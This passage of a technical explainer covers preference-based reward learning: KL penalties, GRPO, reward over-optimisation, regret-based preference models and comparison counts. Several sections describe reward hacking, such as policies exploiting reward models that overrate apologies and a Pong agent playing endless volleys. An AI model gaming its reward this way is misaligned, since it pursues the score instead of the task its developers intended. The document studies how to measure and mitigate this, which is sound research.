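$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

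averaged over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. In practice, developers subtract $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each answer's score. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy loses 1.15 points.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

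where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence about which answers are good.

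Adding a constant to every answer's reward for one prompt doesn't change the policy, because $Z(x)$ cancels it, but rescaling the reward does. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by $e^2 = 7.4$, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by $e^4 = 54.6$. If the labellers had the same tastes but were twice as noisy, the fitted gap of 2 would shrink to 1, and the trained model would favour the better answer much less strongly. Halving $\beta$ would restore the original policy, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model.

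### Standardising rewards within a prompt

Some algorithms discard this scale. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt. In place of an answer's reward $r_i$, it uses the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and so do rewards of 10, 20, 30 and 60. The developer no longer has to match $\beta$ to the reward model's scale, but the algorithm treats a prompt where the choice of answer matters the same as one where it hardly does.

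Vojnovic and Yun point out that with groups of two, the advantage is always 1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse, so the reward magnitudes from the first stage have no effect on it beyond determining the order. In the example by Whitfill and Slocum, correcting a dangerous medical error would get the same advantage as a small improvement on another prompt. Very large groups preserve the relative gaps between answers to one prompt, but the algorithm still divides them by the standard deviation for that prompt.

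When pass/fail rewards are standardised, the average size of the advantage is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of answers that pass. It is therefore about five times as large at a pass rate of 50% as at 1%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would make the ratio about 25 to 1, so standardisation reduces this imbalance. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) nevertheless attributes the neglect of user groups with extreme pass rates to standardisation, and proposes standardising against each group's past rewards instead.

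GRPO's penalty also differs from the usual one. Vojnovic and Yun show that once training settles, it acts like a KL divergence averaged over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's. The resulting policy still raises the probability of answers with higher advantages, but not by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$. To recover the standard solution, a developer would have to restore the usual penalty and stop dividing by the standard deviation.

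### Why too much optimisation lowers quality

All of these methods search for answers with a high fitted reward, which may be high because the answer is good or because the reward model overrates it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the worst 2% of the time. The fitted reward is 60% true quality and 40% spurious score.

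If the spurious score is 1 for the worst answer and 0 for the others, the fitted rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Share of the worst answer | Average fitted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
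| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, and quality rises. As the penalty weakens, the overrated answer comes to receive most of the probability. The fitted reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number would see steady progress. This problem is called *over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

The reward model in this example would do well on a test with answers from the reference policy, because that policy rarely produces the overrated answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general problem as distribution shift, where accuracy on the answers labellers compared doesn't guarantee good results on the answers the optimised policy produces. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers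 containing apologies, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

Random error alone wouldn't necessarily make true quality decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a fitted reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, true quality rises half as fast as the fitted reward but never falls. It falls only if errors are especially large among the highest-scoring answers, as in the table. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also stresses how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

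### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring the decline with human labels would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold model's score. This measures how far a fitted reward departs from the gold model's reward, but the gold model is itself fitted, so the results may differ with human labels.

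They tested reinforcement learning with PPO and also *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then declines. The researchers chose its formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

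Larger reward models led to higher peak scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

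Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each reward model could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons raises the score as much as going from there to 300,000.

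Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is expected to beat the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Finding it costs a KL divergence of about $\ln n$ and requires information about all $n$ answers, while $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. The gain therefore can't exceed

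$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further drift can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

The curve fits well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels, but for the smallest reward model a plain $\ln M$ fits about equally well. The experiments increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts instead of more comparisons. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a direct approximation of $\pi^*$, and did not train a policy.

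Recent training runs show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best true score, 31.2%, at around step 240. By step 600, its true score had fallen, while the score used for training had kept rising, to 72%. The training score came from lists of grading criteria rather than comparisons, so the problem isn't specific to the Bradley-Terry model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as consistent across training methods and model sizes, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds it even in methods without a separate reward model.

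### Penalties and ensembles

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy near answers that the reward model can judge. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It made the policy converge sooner but didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Ensembles are meant to detect the overrated answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores in three ways. One was the plain average, and the other two were pessimistic. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest of the five scores, and *uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from the average.

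Suppose all five models score one answer at about 1.0 and score another at 3.0, 2.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The second answer has the higher plain average (1.3 to 1.0). The first has the higher worst-case score (1.0 to 0.1) and the higher score under a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 (1.0 to 0.44).

Coste and colleagues used a gold model as the labeller and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the pessimistic scores prevented any visible decline in the gold score up to $n = 12{,}500$. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain average still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels.

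With PPO, pessimism reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed $\beta = 0.2$, and the final score was considerably lower. This is good evidence for combining pessimism with a KL penalty. But the models in such an ensemble share their training data and pretrained network, so they can make the same mistakes. If all five overrate apologies, even their lowest score will be too high. The formal guarantees for pessimism also depend on how well the comparisons cover good answers.

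### Fresh comparisons

New labels can correct a shared mistake if they cover the answers the policy now gives. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys, because the early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward. Their normal procedure collected labels throughout training, at a rate that roughly halved when the number of steps doubled.

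*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the same idea for language models. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy. In the first round, once the KL divergence passed about 200, the gold score collapsed and fell below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, although some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

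Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, possibly because this gave it up to four times as much data. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so fresh labels seem to help beyond adding data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although ensembles improved considerably when the reward models were larger.

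Restarting each round's policy from the original model was the most reliable choice. If training instead continued from the previous round's policy and that policy had been over-optimised, it often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. This was partly because its answers had become less varied, so further training had less to select from.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) update the reward model and the language model as each batch of choices arrives. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched conventional training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. It also estimates the reward model's uncertainty, uses that estimate to choose informative comparisons, and adds a small positive amount to each training signal, so the tenfold reduction in labels can't be attributed to fresh labels alone. Asghari and colleagues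 expect the reduction to reach a thousandfold at a million labels, but that figure is an extrapolation.

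## Which steps of a trajectory earned the preference?

Comparisons of trajectories can at best determine differences between total returns, but most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward for each step. Many sets of step rewards give the same totals.

Suppose that in every segment the labellers saw, the robot either stops at the table and sets the cup down, or does neither. The labels imply that the two steps together are worth 2, compared with 0 for ordinary driving. These are some of the ways to split the 2:

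| Reward for stopping at the table | Reward for setting the cup down | Total for both | Total for stopping and driving off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

All four splits fit the labels equally well, but they differ in how they score a robot that stops at the table and then drives off with the cup. Under the first split, that robot scores as high as one that delivers the cup, and it can earn another 2 by coming back and stopping again.

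More comparisons of the same kind won't show which step earned the preference. The standard loss changes both steps' scores by the same amount, so if the two scores can change independently, the difference between them stays the same as before training. Comparisons that include a robot stopping without setting the cup down would show how much each step contributed to the preference.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

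Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it is harmless when the purpose is to find an optimal policy. In a task that ends, $\Phi$ has to be 0 after the end for this to hold.

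In the table example, let $\Phi$ be 1 when the robot has stopped at the table with the cup and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If the original reward was 0 for stopping and 2 for setting the cup down, shaping makes each reward 1. It also makes the reward for driving off −1, so stopping and then driving off still totals 0. The even split in the table leaves the reward for driving off at 0, so the robot gains 1 by stopping and then driving off. Moving reward from one step to an earlier one is harmless only if the reward for every other way of leaving the state between them changes by the same amount.

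### Total reward or regret?

Most methods assume that labellers judge a segment by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where labellers judge by *regret*, or how far the actions fall short of optimal ones. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ the state's optimal value, as in the Bellman equation. The regret of a segment is

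$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

An optimal action adds nothing to the regret, and any other action adds the value lost by taking it. The negative of this amount is the action's *optimal advantage*. Both models use the logistic curve, but the regret model applies it to the difference in regret.

Suppose one clip shows the robot taking two steps along the long route, and another shows it taking one step along it and one back to the door. Each clip has a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 2, so the regret model predicts that 88% of choices will favour the first clip. In an example from the paper, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher partial return because its penalty comes after the clip ends.

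If actions have certain results, the two models are closely related. Negative regret then equals

$$\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}}),$$

which is the partial return after potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$ and no discount. When chance is involved, this expression is a third possible standard, called the *change in expected return*. It gives credit for good luck, while regret does not. For the cup-carrying robot's complete attempts, the three standards give these scores:

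| Trajectory | Partial return | Change in expected return | Negative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick delivery | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| Slow delivery | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Spill | −12 | −18 | −2 |

By regret, a quick delivery is as bad as a spill, since both follow from the decision to take the gap.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret labels for all possible segments determine which policies are optimal, even if the labellers never make mistakes. Only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, so they rank above all others and reveal the optimal actions. Partial-return labels don't guarantee this, as the earlier examples with a risky prize and a long detour showed. But the guarantee for regret labels relies on the demanding assumption that labellers can recognise optimal behaviour before the agent has learned it.

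### What people actually judge

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* used a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to test which model describes people better. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move usually lost 1 or 2. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these rewards as dollar amounts, played the game, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments each. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

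On held-out comparisons, the regret model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer segments that improved the vehicle's position. This is good evidence that labellers consider more than the rewards in a clip. But neither model predicts individual choices well, since these losses correspond to giving the chosen answer a typical probability of 57% and 54%.

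The regret model also needed fewer labels. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, it led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model did, and with 180 or more, both always did. The data included comparisons added specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than a random policy without them.

People's standards can also change with the instructions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) used a similar game and tried to steer labellers towards one standard or the other. The table shows whether the labels fitted the intended model better than a control group's labels did.

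| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each segment's score | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The reworded questions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random tunnels, neither of two rewordings significantly shifted people's answers in the intended direction. One, meant to steer people towards the change in expected return, instead made their answers fit regret significantly better.

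Learned rewards usually improved when labellers followed the model that the algorithm assumed. An exception was the group who learned to calculate partial return and then labelled the same game. Their labels fitted the model better but produced worse policies, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to what partial-return labels leave undetermined. The statistical tests compared individual answers, which weren't independent, and most groups had only nine or ten people, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The large effect of showing labellers a score is more convincing, but calculating that score requires a known reward.

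### Fitting one kind of label with the other model

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when labellers judge by regret but the algorithm models their preferences as based on summed rewards. The algorithm fits a number to each step so that each trajectory's sum helps explain the labels. Those numbers approximate the optimal advantage, but the agent uses them as rewards.

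If the numbers are exact, this mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so the agent gets the highest total by always taking a best action. At the kitchen door, the robot would get 0 for setting out on the long route and −2 for heading into the gap. An agent learns quickly from such immediate feedback. Across 100 random grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward. The agent doesn't even need this further learning, because it can take the highest-scoring action in each state.

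With an imperfect fit, the best action's score may not be exactly 0. If going back and forth between two places has a total score of 0.1, an agent that treats the scores as rewards and doesn't discount will repeat the loop forever. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent will finish the task even when it should carry on. The researchers compared planning with the learned scores as rewards against taking the highest-scoring action directly, in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of them the loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better. Mistaking the scores for rewards is therefore often harmless, but a designer can't easily tell in advance when it will be.

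Scores that represent advantages also depend on the old transition probabilities. If someone moves the chairs apart so that the robot can always get through the gap, the gap is worth 8 and the long way 6, but the robot still avoids the gap because of the learned score of −2.

The opposite error can be more damaging. If labellers judge trajectories by their total reward but the agent treats the fitted numbers as advantages, it takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. At the kitchen door, both first steps have a reward of −1, so the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

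Chatbot training mostly avoids this problem because labellers usually compare single replies, and developers optimise each reply without counting rewards from later turns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that leaving out later rewards makes more sense under the regret model. A labeller who prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer may already have considered the rest of the conversation.

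Muslimani and colleagues note that most preference-based methods still assume partial return. One reason is that fitting a reward to regret labels requires estimating the optimal values again each time the reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximate these values using a fixed set of policies, while contrastive preference learning avoids the calculation by learning a policy directly.

### Updating the policy with whole segments

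Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that much of the trouble comes from training a model on segments and then using it to judge single steps. Their method, for learning from a fixed dataset, fits an advantage function $A$ to comparisons with the usual logistic loss. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those from better segments. The policy maximises

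$$\sum_{\tau} \exp\!\Big(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\Big) \sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the segment's total advantage. A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on fewer segments.

In the table example, suppose the two steps, stopping and setting the cup down, have a total advantage of 2, and $\lambda = 1$. PAWS gives both steps a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, regardless of how the advantage is split between them. If each step were weighted by its own advantage, a split of 2 and 0 would give weights of 7.4 and 1, while an even split would give both steps a weight of 2.7. PAWS doesn't identify which step earned the preference, but its policy no longer depends on an arbitrary split.

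The main test used ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door and inserting a peg. The next table shows average success rates with 50 and 500 comparisons. Behaviour cloning imitates all the data and ignores the preferences. P-IQL is a standard offline method that uses single-step scores.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46% | 57% |
| Inverse preference learning | 46% | 60% |
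| Contrastive preference learning | 43% | 68% |
| P-IQL | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS, simple network | 51% | 78% |
| PAWS, transformer | 52% | 78% |
| Simple network, single-step weights | 40% | 67% |
| Transformer, single-step weights | 44% | 63% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the argument because they differ only in how the policy uses the advantage function. With 500 comparisons, switching to single-step weights lowered success by 11 to 15 percentage points. In another test, the researchers trained the advantage function on 64-step segments and then updated the policy with shorter ones. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 64% with 8.

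On four simulated walking and running tasks, one version of PAWS or another had the highest average return with both 50 and 500 comparisons. Ten people also labelled 50 pairs each for two of the robot-arm tasks. PAWS opened a door up to 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best alternative. It pressed a button 57% of the time, compared with 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

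Two features of the main experiments favour PAWS. The simulated labeller judged segments by the probability that an expert policy would take the same actions, which closely matches the regret model that PAWS assumes. The recorded behaviour came from four policies of different quality, so good actions tended to occur together. This suits PAWS, which gives every action in a segment the same weight, including a bad action in an otherwise good segment. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to work better when good and bad actions alternate at random.

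### Rewards that depend on history

A labeller's view of a step may depend on what came before. They might forgive the robot for brushing against a chair once but not twice. The Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows for this. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, it assumes that people judge segments by a weighted sum of rewards that can depend on earlier steps.

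Such a model can fit preferences that no ordinary step reward can, but it has even more ways to divide the credit. For example, it could give all of a segment's reward to the last step, much as reward models for text score only complete answers.

In the tests by Taranovic and colleagues, the Preference Transformer was the strongest method apart from PAWS, with success rates of 50% and 74%. The two versions of PAWS performed almost identically, although one used a transformer that could draw on the context of the whole segment and the other used a simple network that scored each step separately. At least on these tasks, using whole segments to update the policy seems to have mattered more than letting the scores depend on history.

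### Asking for reasons

A labeller can also say why they preferred one trajectory. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes, in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. If the larger box is red in every comparison, a reward for red fits the labels as well as a reward for size. This is the same ambiguity as with the two steps at the table, but between features instead of steps. The labeller can resolve it by giving the reason "the box is larger".

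Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, $\phi$, and uses a language model to turn the reason into another list, $\psi$. It then splits the trajectory's representation into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Each part contributes to the reward. Training makes the first part explain the preference. A strict version also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories, while a looser version only encourages a smaller difference between its contributions to the two.

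In four simulated tasks, a robot had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube was one colour in training and the other in testing. In a separate test, the reward model was trained on three tasks and applied to a fourth. The table gives the share of new pairs that each model ranked correctly. The first two columns are averages over the four cube tasks.

| Method | Colours swapped, numerical input | Colours swapped, images | New task |
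|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 86.4% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 85.0% | 88.9% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 87.8% | 98.5% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 81.9% | 98.5% | 62.7% |

Reasons helped most with images, where colour is easy to learn. With numerical input, learning from all four tasks together had already removed much of the problem, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Labellers may not have to explain every choice. In a test with two tasks, a model given reasons for only a quarter of the pairs reached 78% accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons. But a program supplied all the reasons and always named the correct feature in the cube tasks, whereas people may give vague or mistaken reasons.

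Nayak and colleagues asked labellers to give reasons for their choices in 350 comparisons of off-road driving. Labellers ticked tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the reward model learned to predict both the tags and the preferences. The researchers also tested a penalty on large step rewards and on sudden changes between consecutive steps. Three people then compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. The results below are for the larger of two weights on the learned reward.

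| Reward model trained with | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Comparisons and the penalty | 82% | 82% |
| Comparisons, reasons and the penalty | 73% | 80% |

Adding reasons to plain comparisons made the robot's driving much more popular with the judges. But the penalty alone did at least as well as the full method on both measures, and it needs no extra work from labellers. In the table example, the penalty would lead to the even split, with a reward of 1 for each step. Part of the benefit of reasons in this experiment may therefore come from making the step rewards more stable, which the penalty also does.

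## How many comparisons are needed?

In the robot studies described so far, people supplied between 50 and 900 comparisons per task. Mathematical guarantees can require many millions, because they have to hold for the hardest problem of a given kind and allow for comparisons that reveal very little, such as one between an excellent attempt and a terrible one. The guarantees are more useful for showing what increases the number of comparisons needed than for predicting that number for a particular robot.

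### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

An agent that learns from comparisons uses up attempts at the task as well as the labeller's time. Wang and colleagues show that learning from comparisons need not increase the number of attempts at all. Their *preference-to-reward interface* sits between the labeller and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and supplies the numbers that the algorithm expects:

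1. The agent makes one attempt with random actions. This trajectory, $\tau_0$, is the fixed reference for all later comparisons.
2. The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.
3. When the learning algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory $\tau$, the interface calculates $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$ under every candidate still in the set.
4. If all these differences agree to within a small tolerance, the interface returns one of them without consulting anyone.
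5. Otherwise, labellers compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, and the interface returns the reward difference implied by their choices, as described earlier.
6. The interface then removes the candidates that fit the measured differences badly.

Suppose the remaining candidates differ only in how much they penalise the robot for brushing against a chair, and the robot touched no chair in the reference attempt. Any new attempt that avoids the chairs can be scored without asking any questions. The first attempt that brushes a chair requires a round of questions, but after that the penalty is known and no more questions are needed.

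The learning algorithm has to tolerate small errors in its rewards, which most standard algorithms do. If it can tolerate an error of $g$, it finds a near-optimal policy in as many attempts as it would need with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the *eluder dimension* of the set of candidate rewards. Roughly, it counts how often, in the worst case, the differences measured so far can fail to settle the next one. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, it is about the number of features. The quantity $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over all the reward gaps that could occur.

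The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so an agent that practises a million times needs no more labels than one that practises a thousand times. If labellers instead judged every attempt, their work would grow with the number of attempts, and training would have to pause for each answer. Fitting a complete reward before training starts is hard without a good initial dataset, because someone has to explore the environment to collect trajectories for comparison. Wang and colleagues point out that this exploration is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

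Suppose a task has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, and labellers compare single steps. The agent gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ attempts and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. With 50 combinations of state and action, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula for comparisons gives 25 million before dividing by the squared slope, $\alpha^2$.

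Comparing whole trajectories requires more comparisons, because the number needed then grows with the cube of the reward's complexity. Wang and colleagues reduce this to linear growth by building the comparisons into the learning algorithm, but the number then also depends on how hard the transition probabilities are to learn.

Asking labellers to rank $K$ trajectories at once can reduce the number of questions by a factor of up to about $K$. But the proof has labellers rank several copies of the same two trajectories and assumes that the resulting pairwise judgements are independent. Wang and colleagues doubt that people would judge this way.

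### The cost of a flat link function

The slope $\alpha$ matters because the interface uses the link function to infer reward gaps from labellers' choices. A small change in the gap noticeably changes those choices where the curve is steep, but hardly affects them where it is flat, because labellers there nearly always agree. The table shows how quickly the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows.

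| Reward gap | Share of choices for the worse trajectory | Slope | 1 / slope² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.000045 | 485 million |

At a gap of 10, labellers pick the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 11 about once in 60,000. Telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons. If labellers compare single steps worth between 0 and 1, the gap never exceeds 1 and the slope stays above 0.19, so the problem arises mainly with whole trajectories. Comparing all the agent's attempts with one fixed random attempt makes the problem worse, because the gap grows as the agent improves.

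Using the squared slope overestimates the number of comparisons needed for the logistic curve. When labellers nearly always agree, their average answer varies little from sample to sample, so it is easier to measure. Measuring one gap to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/(\text{slope} \times \varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, or $22{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ at a gap of 10. This number still grows exponentially with the gap, but each extra unit multiplies it by 2.7 instead of 7.4.

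Comparing trajectories of similar quality helps more. Suppose nine other trajectories are evenly spaced between the two that are 10 apart. Labellers can then compare neighbours, and the algorithm can add up the ten gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this needs about 43 times fewer comparisons than judging the two ends directly to reach the same accuracy. An agent that improves gradually produces such intermediate trajectories, so updating the reference as the agent improves could avoid many of the comparisons. However, this calculation covers only the gap between one pair of trajectories, so it isn't a guarantee for a complete learning algorithm.

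Two recent analyses keep the exponential dependence in their guarantees. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies them by a constant $\beta$ before applying the logistic curve, so $\beta$ is the largest possible gap. Its stated bound for comparisons omits a factor that depends on $\beta$. The bound in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) includes constants that describe the comparison model over the full range of returns.

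How much this matters depends on what the agent has to decide. If the robot can avoid spills entirely, its reward estimate only has to make a spill far worse than a slow delivery. If every route carries some risk of a spill, the estimate also has to be accurate about how much worse, and that takes many comparisons on the flat part of the curve.

### Regret while the agent learns

A patient in a clinical trial or a person living with a robot is also affected by the bad attempts an agent makes while it learns. Theorists measure how bad these attempts are by their *regret*, the total shortfall from what the best policy would have achieved.

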